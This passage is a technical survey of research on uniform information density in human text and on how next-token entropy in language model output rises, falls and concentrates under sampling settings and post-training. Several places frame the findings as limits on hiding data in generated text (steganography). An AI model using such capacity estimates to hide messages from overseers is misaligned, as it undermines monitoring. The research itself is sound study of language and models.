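|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 15.8 | 36 |
| 1, 5, 1, 5 | 12 | 17.0 | 52 |

With k = 2, moving one bit from a 5-bit word to a 1-bit word saves 25 − 16 = 9 units of effort and adds 4 − 1 = 3. Every such move lowers the total until all four words carry the same number of bits. The same holds for any k above 1, but the saving shrinks quickly as k approaches 1. At k = 1.25, the uneven version takes 7 percent more effort than the even one.

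Because each word takes a fixed effort c, spreading a message over more and more words eventually increases the total effort. With k = 2, N words that share S bits evenly take S²/N + cN units of effort, which is lowest when each word carries √c bits. If c is 9, the best rate is 3 bits per word. Minimizing effort therefore requires a particular rate as well as an even one.

Whether k exceeds 1 is unclear. Most studies of reading times have found a linear relationship (k = 1). Meister and colleagues tested a range of values for k on four collections of English reading times, two from eye tracking and two from experiments in which readers uncovered a text word by word. The best-fitting value was often slightly above 1, but they could not reject k = 1 in any of the four.

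They got a clearer result from people's judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable English. A k above 1 fitted these judgments significantly better under every model except an n-gram model. But an unacceptable sentence often contains a word that doesn't belong, and such a word has a high surprisal whether or not people prefer evenly spread information. Juzek (2024), in *Signal Smoothing and Syntactic Choices*, also notes that speakers do not normally consider ungrammatical sentences as options.

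Brothers and Kuperberg reported in 2021 that reading time depends linearly on a word's raw probability, which, if correct, would reverse the argument for spreading information evenly. A drop from 1/2 to 1/4 would slow a reader far more than a drop from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000, although both add one bit of surprisal, so concentrating the surprisal in a few words would minimize reading time. When Meister and colleagues tested raw probability on their own data, it fitted less well than surprisal did.

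### The optional "that"

The standard example of UID is the optional "that" in English sentences such as "My boss confirmed (that) we were absolutely crazy". After "confirmed", a listener doesn't yet know whether a clause or a noun phrase such as "my request" is coming. Without "that", the word "we" has to convey both that a clause has started and that it starts with "we".

Suppose the probability that a clause follows "confirmed" is 1/8 (3 bits), and the probability that a clause starts with "we" is 1/16 (4 bits). If the speaker omits "that", "we" carries all 7 bits. If she includes it, "that" carries 3 bits and "we" carries 4. (This ignores the surprisal of the choice to include or omit "that".) After "think", the probability of a clause might be 7/8. Then "that" would take only 0.2 bits off the next word, which is hardly enough to justify an extra word. UID therefore predicts that speakers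 use "that" more often before clauses that are hard to predict.

Levy and Jaeger tested this on relative clauses, as in "the book (that) she wrote". They used a probabilistic model of sentence production to estimate how predictable each clause was, then a logistic regression to test whether predictability affected whether speakers said "that". They found that it did, even after controlling for many other influences. Jaeger later found the same pattern in clauses like the one about the boss, with information density among the most important factors. *The Role of UID for the Usage of Verb Phrase Ellipsis* lists similar results for other omissions, including case markers in Japanese, articles in German newspapers and subjects in Russian.

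This is good evidence that predictability affects what people leave out, but it is less clear that they do so to spread surprisal evenly across the sentence. Juzek suggests that adding "that" works like lengthening a syllable, and that the effect therefore fits Aylett and Turk's hypothesis about speech and doesn't extend to grammar in general.

### Two ways to measure evenness

Studies of single words like "that" don't require a measure of evenness for a whole sentence, but broader tests do. Researchers mostly use two. The global measure is the variance of surprisal around the text's mean, μ:

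global = (1/n) × Σ (sᵢ − μ)²

The local measure is the average squared change from one word to the next:

local = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)²

On both measures, a lower score means a more even text. The storm sentence from the first section has surprisals of 1, 4, 3, 6, 2, 3 and 2 bits, with a mean of 3. Its global score is (4 + 1 + 0 + 9 + 1 + 0 + 1)/7, or about 2.3. Its local score is (9 + 1 + 9 + 16 + 1 + 1)/6, or about 6.2. Sorting the surprisals into 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 6 leaves the global score at 2.3 but lowers the local score to about 1.2. A text could therefore rise gradually from very low to very high surprisal and still score as even on the local measure.

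The global measure also depends on which mean is used. If the average for the whole language were 5 bits, the storm sentence's variance around that average would be 44/7, or about 6.3. This is 4 more than the variance around the sentence's own mean, and the 4 is the squared distance between the two means. The choice matters for a text with no entropy, which gets a perfect score of 0 on both standard measures but 25 around the language-wide mean.

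Meister and colleagues compared these measures by how much each improved predictions of reading times (the first four columns) and acceptability (the last two). Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within a column.

| Predictor | Dundee | Brown | Provo | Natural Stories | CoLA | BNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local measure | 1.93 | 1.08 | 2.15 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 4.88 |
| Variance around the sentence's mean | 2.01 | 1.16 | 2.59 | 0.80 | 1.86 | 7.56 |
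| Variance around the language's mean | 2.37 | 1.37 | 2.46 | 0.73 | 5.64 | 11.26 |
| Total surprisal | 4.93 | 2.38 | 3.07 | 1.58 | 5.28 | 13.89 |

The local measure of evenness performs worst of the three in all six collections, and the measure based on the language-wide mean does better than the one based on the sentence's own mean in four. When Meister and colleagues tested the reading times of single words, broader averages again tended to predict them better than the average of the last few words did. They suggest that people regress towards an information rate typical of the language as a whole.

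Total surprisal (bottom row) does not measure evenness, yet it does better than every measure of evenness in five of the six collections. Variance around the language's mean partly reflects total surprisal, since a sentence of generally improbable words is far from that mean even if surprisal is constant across the sentence. Some of the advantage of this variance measure may therefore come from total surprisal and not from any dislike of unevenness.

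### Do people choose the more even wording?

Juzek tested UID on 936 pairs of English sentences covering nine constructions. One sentence in each pair came from a corpus, and the other was an invented alternative with the same meaning. If UID guides people's choices, the corpus sentence should usually be the more even one. Juzek calculated surprisal with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and modified the two measures to use absolute differences instead of squared ones.

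The words of one real sentence, "It is tough to score", carry 5.33, 1.93, 7.47, 0.30 and 8.14 bits. Those of its invented alternative, "To score is tough", carry 6.76, 9.48, 6.45 and 9.72 bits. The alternative is much smoother by both measures, so UID predicts the wrong sentence. On average over the nine constructions, choosing the smoother sentence identified the real one 53 percent of the time with the local measure and 52 percent with the global measure. Always choosing the more common form in the data would have been right 55 percent of the time. Choosing the sentence with lower average surprisal, regardless of evenness, was right 64 percent of the time.

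The success of that last rule is partly circular, as Juzek points out, because a model gives high surprisal to wordings that people rarely use. The test also ignored all other influences on the choice, such as rhythm and emphasis. UID is only supposed to hold when other things are equal, so the test could easily miss a weak preference. Still, Juzek cites negative results for Hindi word order, Mandarin classifiers and several English alternations. Published studies in favour outnumber mixed and negative ones by more than three to one, but researchers are less likely to publish a negative result.

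Speakers usually have more than two options, and Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair (2026), in *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue*, tried to include more of them. They took 309 utterances from recorded telephone conversations, cut each one after its main verb, and had GPT-4o write other endings. Some were paraphrases of what the person actually said. Others only had to fit the conversation. Utting and colleagues then used GPT-2 to check how often the real ending scored best:

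| The real ending was the best by | Among paraphrases | Among any plausible endings |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest surprisal | 53.4% | 15.2% |
| Local evenness | 34.1% | 16.2% |
| Global evenness | 24.1% | 19.3% |
| Fewest words | 28.6% | 26.6% |
| Chance | 16.5% | 7.2% |

Evenness beats chance in both columns, which gives some support to UID. But among wordings with the same meaning, low surprisal predicts what people say far better. Utting and colleagues also compared the real ending with each alternative in turn. People favoured the more even ending when the alternative was a paraphrase, but the less even one when the alternative merely fitted the conversation. It would be hard to draw a general rule about even text from these results. The preference for low surprisal reduces the number of bits in an utterance but does not spread them out.

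### Word order

Evenness could also come from a language's grammar, without speakers choosing it sentence by sentence. Clark, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order*, use a toy language to show how order alone can matter. It has four equally likely sentences, aw, ax, by and bz, and each letter carries 1 bit. If the sentences are reversed to wa, xa, yb and zb, the first letter carries 2 bits and the second carries none, because a always follows w or x, and b always follows y or z. Each sentence still carries 2 bits in total, but they are spread less evenly.

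Clark and colleagues rearranged Wikipedia text in ten languages. One version reversed every sentence, and another listed each sentence's words from most to least frequent. Others followed invented grammars, some random and some designed to be efficient. The researchers trained a separate model on about 20 million words of each version and compared how even the surprisals were.

The real word order spread information more evenly than its reverse in eight of the ten languages, including every language in which the verb normally comes before the object, though the evidence for Hungarian, one of the eight, varied with the measure. The exceptions were Turkish and Hindi, which put the object before the verb. Only sorting the words by frequency consistently spread information at least as evenly as the real order, but that would give "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" the same word order.

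Reversing a text cannot change its true entropy, yet the models assigned slightly higher surprisal to reversed text, so they probably learn real word order a little better. Clark and colleagues got similar results when they controlled for average surprisal, and they conclude only that the results are compatible with a pressure towards evenness. They also show that evenness competes with other things a language has to do. For example, a language could spread information more evenly than English but leave people unable to express who did what to whom.

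### Rises and falls in longer texts and conversations

Within a longer text, surprisal rises and falls in partly predictable ways. Tsipidi, Nowak and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story*, studied 347 *Wall Street Journal* articles and 256 specialist texts in Spanish. Linguists had already analysed each text as a tree, dividing it into parts that explain, support or follow from each other, then dividing those parts again until they were about the size of a clause. Tsipidi and colleagues found that a token's position in this tree helps to predict its surprisal, generally more than its position in sentences and paragraphs does. The improvement was reliable but small, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

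In a follow-up, *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2025) asked whether the rises and falls are periodic. They fitted sine waves to the surprisals of texts in six languages, scaling the waves so that a whole number of cycles filled each clause-sized unit, sentence or paragraph. Waves scaled to the clause-sized units worked best in every language except Spanish. Adding these waves to a model that already included the distance to the nearest boundary and the surprisal of the previous token reduced the squared prediction error by about 5 percent in English and 9 percent in German. So surprisal is partly periodic, but the periodicity explains little of its value at any particular token.

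The pattern is much stronger at the boundaries. In the German texts, the last token of a sentence had an average surprisal of 1.07, and the first token of the next sentence had 7.06. Tsipidi and colleagues found the same jump in all six languages, for paragraphs and clause-sized units as well as for sentences. Punctuation probably explains part of the jump, since the last token of a sentence is often an easily predicted full stop, but the start of a sentence also tends to introduce something new.

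This unevenness slightly supports reading (d), which requires enough surprisal in every long window. If surprisal rises again at the start of each sentence, a window of several sentences will usually contain some high values. But this pattern is an average over human text, and a sentence in a list or a standard form may be as predictable at its start as at its end.

Tsipidi and colleagues describe Giulianelli and Fernández (2021) as finding weak evidence that conversations keep a constant information rate. Giulianelli and Fernández compared whole utterances, whereas Meister and colleagues had compared words, but both studies found more evenness by the global measure than by the local one. In another 2021 study, Giulianelli, Sinclair and Fernández examined dialogues between people working on a task together and related changes in surprisal to the units into which the task divides the conversation.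 Other researchers have found that surprisal shifts when the topic does. A conversation can therefore stay near its average surprisal over many turns while individual turns are far from it. Repetition also produces stretches of low surprisal, and it helps speakers keep a conversation going while they plan what to say next.

Writers may have reasons to spread information unevenly. Tsipidi and colleagues suggest that surprising passages may hold a reader's attention, that repetitions and summaries may reinforce new information, and that conventions such as rhyme make some words more predictable. They also cite a 2023 study by Venkatraman and colleagues in which less even texts tended to be of higher quality when total surprisal was the same.

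### Context can smooth a text by emptying it

Most of these studies estimate surprisal from the words alone, but people often talk about things they can see. Gay, Haley and colleagues measured the surprisal of image captions in 30 languages, with and without showing the model the image (*Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?*, 2026). Surprisal was more even within captions by both measures when the model saw the image, except in Telugu, where it was less even by both, and Arabic, where it was less even by the local measure only.

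An example from the same study shows why this is not necessarily good for hiding data. For the caption "A polar bear is swimming", the surprisals are:

| | A | polar | bear | is | swimming | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the image | 10.34 | 7.87 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 2.95 | 4.44 | 4.46 |
| With the image | 10.45 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.39 | 2.55 | 4.44 |

The standard deviation falls very slightly, so the caption counts as more even with the image. But the image removes over 40 percent of the total surprisal and raises the first word's share of the remainder from 47 to 82 percent. Gay and colleagues also divided the standard deviation by the mean to measure relative unevenness. By that measure, the caption's unevenness rises from 1.01 to 1.74, and captions became less even in all 30 languages. Gay and colleagues suspect that this measure is a less reliable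 guide to reading effort for short captions. It is still more informative than the standard deviation about where the bits are.

Results from illustrated stories in 13 languages were more consistent, and relative unevenness mostly stayed level or fell. Earlier text evened out the surprisal within a paragraph much more than the paragraph's picture did, and having both evened it out slightly more. The variance of surprisal dropped over the first few paragraphs of a story and then levelled off. Context reduced surprisal most at the beginnings of sentences and paragraphs, where it was highest.

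Some words provide more of this context than others. Lin and Zeldes (2026), in *Expect the Unexpected?*, studied about 70,000 mentions of people, things and ideas in 16 kinds of English text. They rated the importance of each person, thing or idea by how many of five summaries of the text mentioned it. To see how much naming an important one helps prediction, they put its name before sentences from the same document and measured the surprisal of those sentences. In an article about discrimination, for example, they compared the prompts "Discrimination:" and "Psychologists:".

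Sentences were more predictable after important names. With only the main noun as the prompt, average surprisal was about half a standard deviation lower for the most important names than for unimportant ones. This standard deviation is between prompts from the same document and may be small in bits. The effect was clear in academic writing, fiction and biographies, but not in conversations or video blogs, where the subject changes more often. Knowing the subject may therefore reduce surprisal more in texts that stick to one subject.

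Lin and Zeldes also report that important names are themselves more surprising than unimportant ones. The difference is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and it reverses in their regression, which accounts for the length and position of each mention. The evidence that important names make other text more predictable is much stronger.

### A preference among wordings sets no minimum

UID compares different ways of saying the same thing. Suppose a message has two possible six-word wordings, one with surprisals of 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 and 8 bits and the other with 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 16. UID predicts that people will tend to choose the first. If they do, the hypothesis is right even though the first four words carry no information, and the same would be true if both wordings began with a thousand more such words. When someone quotes a law or fills in a standard form, only one wording is acceptable,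 so a preference among wordings can't affect the text.

The effort argument doesn't set a minimum surprisal either. It penalises words that carry too much information, but a word with zero surprisal takes only the fixed effort c. Speakers may save effort by dropping such words when the grammar allows it, as with "that" after "think", but this is also a preference. The version of UID with a language-wide target does count a flat text with no entropy as bad, but it concerns average distance from the target, so it allows long stretches far from it.

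A cryptographer who needs reading (d) therefore can't rely on UID, however strong the evidence for UID becomes. UID is also a hypothesis about people, who can compare wordings before they speak. Ordinary sampling software doesn't compare finished sentences, so any evenness in a model's output has to come from the model's probabilities.

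## How entropy changes as a model writes

When researchers score human text with a model, a bad prediction at one position doesn't change the words that follow, because a person has already written them. When a model writes, the sampling software appends each token it draws, and the model computes its next probabilities from the extended text, so every draw affects all the later ones.

This feedback can raise or lower entropy. After a token that makes little sense, the model has to continue a text unlike those it trained on, so it may spread its probability over thousands of tokens. An opening such as "Here are five tips" makes much of what follows predictable, and a phrase that has already appeared three times is likely to appear again. Researchers have measured both rising and falling entropy, sometimes in nearly the same model.

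### Average surprisal follows average entropy

One regularity holds in both cases. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the average surprisal of a long sampled text gets close to the average next-token entropy along that same text. If sᵢ is the surprisal of token i and Hᵢ is the next-token entropy at its position, given the tokens actually drawn before it, then

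(1/n) Σ sᵢ − (1/n) Σ Hᵢ → 0

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows.

The proof uses the differences dᵢ = sᵢ − Hᵢ. Whatever the text so far, the next difference has a mean of zero, because Hᵢ is by definition the mean surprisal at that position. The differences are therefore uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. If each has a standard deviation of 2 bits, the average difference has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits after 100 tokens and 0.02 bits after 10,000. The proof requires a cap on surprisal, which exists if every token the software can draw has at least some fixed minimum probability, such as 10⁻¹⁰. It doesn't require the tokens to be independent or the statistics of the text to stay the same throughout.

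Mudireddy and colleagues tested the result on texts of up to 10,240 tokens generated by GPT-2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the examples they plotted, average surprisal stayed within two standard deviations of average entropy, but for text from other sources it did not. Under Llama, a *Harper's Magazine* article had an average surprisal several standard deviations above the average entropy. The model had memorised an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland*, so the excerpt's average entropy was only 0.11 bits, and its average surprisal was several standard deviations below that.

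Under this theorem, the two averages can rise and fall together, and as Mudireddy and colleagues point out, neither has to settle at any value, so the theorem does not prove that entropy is constant. For example, in the collection from the first section, every text carries 4 bits per token in one half and none in the other. A model could produce this collection by choosing at random which half to make fully predictable, then picking among 16 equally likely tokens throughout the other. Surprisal would equal next-token entropy at every token, so the theorem would hold exactly, but half of each text could not hide any information.

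The theorem also relates each text's average surprisal only to that same text's average entropy, so one response can average 4 bits per token and another 0.1. It is mainly useful in practice because it makes average surprisal a good substitute for average entropy in long sampled texts. Surprisal takes less computation, since it requires only the probability of the sampled token, while entropy requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every position.

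### The upward drift

Other models also show the increase found in GPT-2 in 2019, when the entropy of its own long outputs was much higher than its surprisal on human text. Braverman and colleagues found an increase of 0.3 to 1.4 bits per step in all four models they examined, and their plots show entropy climbing quickly as the output gets longer.

They also proved that a model can predict human text extremely well and still have this problem. For example, a model might predict perfectly except that, at each of 1,000 steps, it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of switching permanently to random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. This flaw adds at most about 0.0014 bits per token to its surprisal on human text, which is too little to notice. But by the end of 1,000 steps, 63 percent of the texts it generates have switched to random tokens, which have 15.6 bits of entropy each. If the entropy was 3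 bits before the switch, the average at the last position is about 11 bits, although each individual text is at either 3 or 15.6.

That is a worst case, and it shows only that drift is possible. Cao and colleagues looked for drift in 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of human-written text from a Wikipedia article, a story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. The rise in entropy described earlier appeared in averages over 5,000 of these continuations.

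Cao and colleagues measured the gap between a model's average entropy on its own output and its average surprisal on human text. For articles and stories, the gap shrank very little with scale, roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model 100 times larger would still have about 80 percent of it. For code, the power was about −0.3, which would leave about 25 percent.

Their explanation is that models derail on rare material. In a simplified version, a model writes normally until it draws a token that it saw only once in training, and from then on its entropy is higher by a fixed amount C. If the chance of this is q at each step, average entropy at step t is about

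H₀ + q × t × C

as long as q × t is small, which is a straight upward line. More training data reduces q, but there are always more rare items left in the tail of the language. The simplified model predicts that this reduction is very slow for prose and faster for code, where rare items make up less of the total. The measured powers are close to the predictions, though three datasets can't establish the relationship.

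The rising average also includes texts that fail in opposite ways. Cao and colleagues printed excerpts of Wikipedia-style text from Qwen2.5 14B, a model from Alibaba, with average entropies from 0.1 to 11 bits per token. The lowest-entropy excerpt reproduced an article about an episode of *The Office* almost verbatim, and another low one was a numbered list of storms. The highest was a jumble of code fragments and stray symbols. The coherent excerpts averaged about 3.7 bits. Much of the extra entropy in long outputs therefore comes from incoherent text.

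### What temperature and truncation do

Developers usually prevent this kind of derailment by changing the probabilities before the software draws each token. Temperature sampling raises every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities.

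The first section listed probabilities for the token after "The storm reached": 1/2 for "the", 1/4 for "land", 1/8 for "us", 1/16 for "its" and 1/64 for each of four cities. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which raises "the" to 75 percent. Top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps the first four tokens and removes the cities. The table compares this position with one where the model gives 99 percent to one token and 1 percent to another.

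| Setting | Entropy after "The storm reached" (bits) | Entropy at the 99-to-1 position (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2.00 | 0.081 |
| Top-p at 0.9 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.08 | 0.0015 |
| Temperature 0.5, then top-p at 0.9 | 0.72 | 0 |

Lowering the temperature halves the entropy at the open position but divides it by more than 50 at the nearly forced one. Top-p sampling at 0.9 leaves only one token to choose wherever that token already has a probability of at least 90 percent. These settings therefore lower the total entropy and make it relatively more uneven across positions, and they can leave a stretch that had very little entropy with none.

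Truncation settings can also reverse the trend along a text. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) generated text with a small GPT-2 and varied only the truncation. With low values of k or p, perplexity dropped as the text got longer and the model fell into repetition (the "boredom trap"). With high values, perplexity rose and the text became incoherent (the "confusion trap").

Basu and colleagues computed surprisal from the model's unmodified probabilities, but the software drew tokens from the truncated ones. If k is 1, the software always picks the most likely token, so the text contains no random choice. The unmodified model would still give "the" a surprisal of 1 bit. Perplexity in their experiments therefore measures how predictable the text was under the unmodified probabilities, not how random the sampling was. Only the probabilities the software draws from matter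 for hiding data.

The paper's proposed remedy, also called Mirostat, comes closest to enforcing constant surprisal. The user sets a target surprisal. After each token, the software compares that token's surprisal with the target and adjusts k, the number of candidate tokens kept for the next step. In GPT-2 texts of 200 tokens, this kept average surprisal close to the target with little variation, for targets below about 5 bits. However, Mirostat controls only the average over the text. Truncation can only remove options, so where the model gives one token nearly all the probability, no value of k can make another token likely.

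### A falling branching factor

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, report the opposite of upward drift. They measure the branching factor, defined as

B = exp(H(Y₁, …, Y_N) / N)

where H is the entropy of the whole response in nats and N is its length. With entropy in bits, the formula is 2 raised to the average entropy per token, so it counts equally likely options just as perplexity does. Halving the branching factor takes away one bit per token.

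No one can compute H exactly, because it involves every possible response. Yang and colleagues sampled 50 responses per prompt. For short responses they averaged the next-token entropies, and for longer ones they used average surprisal, relying on the theorem by Mudireddy and colleagues. They then averaged over the 50 responses, took the exponential and averaged over prompts. The estimated entropy kept rising as they increased the number of samples from 4 to 64, so they advise reading the absolute values as lower bounds.

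Yang and colleagues ran their main experiments on base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. The tasks were exam questions, news articles, stories, writing that had to avoid certain words, and continuations of random strings. They calculated the branching factor for every five tokens of output and found that it usually fell as the response went on, in both base and post-trained models. They found the same decline in summaries, in other languages and in models from the Qwen and OLMo families.

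The decline also appeared after prompts made of random strings, so it doesn't depend on a meaningful task. To investigate the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random tokens and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped at the replacement and then generally fell again. They conclude that the branching factor falls because the model conditions on its own output, and that post-training affects how low it is and how fast it falls.

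The experiment clearly shows that unexpected content can raise entropy again. It is weaker evidence that the model's own output lowers entropy, because the random tokens that replaced the original ones were both nonsensical and not written by the model. Replacing the opening with coherent human writing would separate these two effects. Surprisal also falls steeply over the opening words of human documents, which the model didn't write, so some of the decline in entropy may come from having more context, whoever wrote it.

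New information had a similar effect in a simulated task. Yang and colleagues gave models a plan, such as a robot's route through a warehouse, followed by a message from the environment. The branching factor was generally higher when the message reported that a cart was blocking the route, or contained only random characters, than when it reported normal progress. The increase was smaller in heavily post-trained models. Longer prompts had no consistent effect. More headline text made news articles more predictable, but a longer list of forbidden words raised the branching factor.

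### Why the trends disagree

Cao and colleagues saw entropy rise, while Yang and colleagues saw it fall. Differences in model size and training don't explain this, because both groups tested a base version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Both also asked models to write stories.

The sampling settings differed. Cao and colleagues plotted entropy for unmodified probabilities, while Yang and colleagues discarded up to a tenth of the probability at every step. The discarded portion contains the rare tokens that, according to Cao and colleagues, derail models. The GPT-2 experiments show that truncation alone can reverse the trend, so it is the most likely explanation, though the point of reversal probably varies between models.

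The studies also started measuring at different points. Yang and colleagues began with the first token after a prompt, when a story or an answer can begin in many ways. Cao and colleagues began 128 tokens into a text written by a person, after most of the steep opening decline typical of human documents. Both results could therefore be right about the same model. Its entropy may fall over the first hundred tokens or so, then climb slowly if nothing removes the rare tokens.

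Short responses dropping out of the average could also affect the curves. Repeating the GPT-2 experiment on a recent model, using the same prompts and changing only the truncation, would show how much each explanation contributes.

Either way, average entropy is not the same at every position in the models' own text in these experiments, so reading (a) fails there. As with human text, this doesn't settle whether Zamir's condition holds, because the average can rise even when some responses have fallen into repetition.

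### What post-training removes

Post-training had a much larger effect than position. Yang and colleagues found that it typically divided the branching factor by two to five, a loss of about 1 to 2.3 bits per token. At the start of a response, post-training sometimes reduced the factor from about 12 to 1.2, which lowers the entropy from 3.6 bits to 0.26, a drop of over 90 percent. In their comparison of Llama models, post-training affected the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did.

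They also measured how much each stage of post-training contributed to the drop. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method, which means that the model produces responses, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. In one publicly released series of models, the branching factor for story writing was:

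| Stage | Branching factor | Average entropy (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 4.05 | 2.02 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.35 | 1.23 |
| After DPO as well | 2.17 | 1.12 |
| After PPO instead of DPO | 2.17 | 1.12 |

Imitation lowered entropy by about 0.8 bits per token here, and reinforcement learning lowered it by only another 0.1. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses avoided part of the drop from reinforcement learning. The stage that causes the larger drop varies between models. It was supervised fine-tuning in the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but DPO in the 13-billion version.

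These figures come from training on human preferences, and they don't show what happens when developers use lengthy reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason. Entropy can be expected to fall in that case, because making rewarded tokens more likely takes probability away from the alternatives. If entropy falls too far, the model's attempts all look alike and the model has little left to learn from. Yang and colleagues cite several 2025 papers in which researchers use next-token entropy to control how much a model varies its attempts, including one by Ganqu Cui and colleagues on the "entropy mechanism" of reinforcement learning.

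Their own evidence about reasoning models is indirect. They tested versions of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. On exam questions, these versions had a lower branching factor than ordinary post-trained Llama models at every length compared, even near the start, so their longer answers don't fully explain the difference.

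Sampling settings can hide most of the effect of post-training. On science and mathematics questions, with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had a branching factor of 1.31 as a base model and 1.28 after post-training. The version trained on R1's output had 1.23. All three figures correspond to less than 0.4 bits per token, so using a base model doesn't guarantee high entropy, though exam questions may allow few plausible continuations under any settings.

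Cao and colleagues found that post-training lowers entropy too far in the largest models, below their surprisal on human text. But in their Llama 3 experiments, post-training seemed to widen the gap between entropy and surprisal. They suspect that the software split text into tokens incorrectly for those models, which is plausible because Yang and colleagues measured large reductions in entropy in the same family.

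Post-training may mostly select predictable ways of writing that the base model has already learned. To test this, Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B answer questions, with a much smaller post-trained model supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these interventions came early in the answer. The base model's branching factor then dropped quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. A few assistant-style words, such as "Sure", can therefore lower a base model's entropy towards that of a post-trained one. This means the entropy available for hiding data in a base model's output depends on how the text begins, as well as on the model and the sampling settings.

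### Less entropy per token, but longer responses

Post-training can lower the entropy per token without lowering the total, because it also changes how much a model writes. If a base model writes 50 tokens at 2 bits each and its post-trained version writes 400 tokens at 0.5 bits each, the total entropy rises from 100 bits to 200.

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) propose Canopy Entropy, a measure that includes response length, in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. It adds up the next-token entropies along a response until the end marker, counting the choice between stopping and continuing, and averages this total over responses and prompts. They prove that this average equals the joint entropy of a response's length and content. The exponential of Canopy Entropy is the effective number of complete responses the model might give, just as the branching factor is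 the effective number of next tokens.

Including length also shows that "average entropy per token" can mean two things. Suppose a model writes a 10-token response with 3 bits per token and a 990-token response with 0.3 bits per token. Weighting the two responses equally, as the branching factor does, gives an average of 1.65 bits. Dividing the total of 327 bits by the 1,000 tokens gives 0.33. The first figure mostly reflects how open the short response was, so the second is a much better guide to a typical token.

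Cheng and colleagues tested several model families on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. Fine-tuning generally lowered both entropy per token and total entropy, by amounts that depended heavily on the task. Longer responses can in principle make up for lower entropy per token, as in the example above, but they usually didn't in these tests.

They also compared longer and shorter responses to the same prompt. In base models, the longer responses often had less entropy per token. Fine-tuning mostly shifted this correlation between length and entropy per token from negative towards positive. This matters for reading (c), that total surprisal grows in proportion to length, because a response twice as long has, on average, less than twice the total entropy if the correlation is negative and more than twice if it is positive. The correlation is across whole responses, so it is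 compatible with the decline within each response that Yang and colleagues measured. A long response can have more entropy per token than a short one and still have most of its entropy near the beginning.

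## How unevenly entropy is shared among tokens

A response that averages half a bit of entropy per token could have half a bit at every token, or ten bits at one token in twenty and zero at the rest. Researchers distinguish these cases by measuring the next-token entropy at many positions and counting how many fall in each range.

Next-token entropy can differ greatly between positions. *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text* (Dai and Cai, 2019) gives two examples from the smallest GPT-2. After "I like your", the entropy was 11.2 bits, equivalent to a choice among about 2,350 equally likely tokens. It was only 0.43 bits after "It is on top", where "of" is overwhelmingly likely to come next.

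Dai and Cai also examined 2,000 positions in text sampled from GPT-2. They divided the vocabulary at random into eight equal groups and calculated how far the entropy across the groups fell below 3 bits at each position, 3 bits being the entropy when all eight groups are equally likely. The shortfall was small at most positions, but its distribution had a second peak near 3 bits, where one group had almost all the probability. At many of those positions, a single token must have been nearly certain.

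### Half the tokens supply almost nothing

In recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, most tokens are nearly forced. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured next-token entropy for more than a million tokens sampled from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 1. The model was working on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Entropy was below 0.01 for 50.64 percent of the tokens, so the most likely token at those positions had a probability above 99.8 percent. Only 20 percent of the tokens had an entropy above 0.672.

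Wang and colleagues don't specify the base of their logarithm. If they used nats, as is common in machine learning, 0.672 is 0.97 bits, about the entropy of a coin flip. If they used bits, 0.672 is the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of about 82 and 18 percent.

The nearly forced half of tokens contributes less than 4 percent of the total entropy. It adds at most 0.5064 × 0.01, or about 0.005, to the average per token, while the top fifth adds at least 0.2 × 0.672, or about 0.134. These thresholds don't determine the top fifth's exact share, because the remaining 30 percent of tokens could have any entropy between 0.01 and 0.672.

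Three papers from 2026 confirm the general pattern. Guan, Li and colleagues, in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring*, collected 45.9 million tokens from three models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. The 60 percent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. In *Cliff Tokens*, a study of the tokens at which mathematical solutions go wrong, the entropy distribution peaks near zero for seven models. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* reports that only one token in 200 had an entropy above about 1.6 in two datasets of mathematical reasoning.

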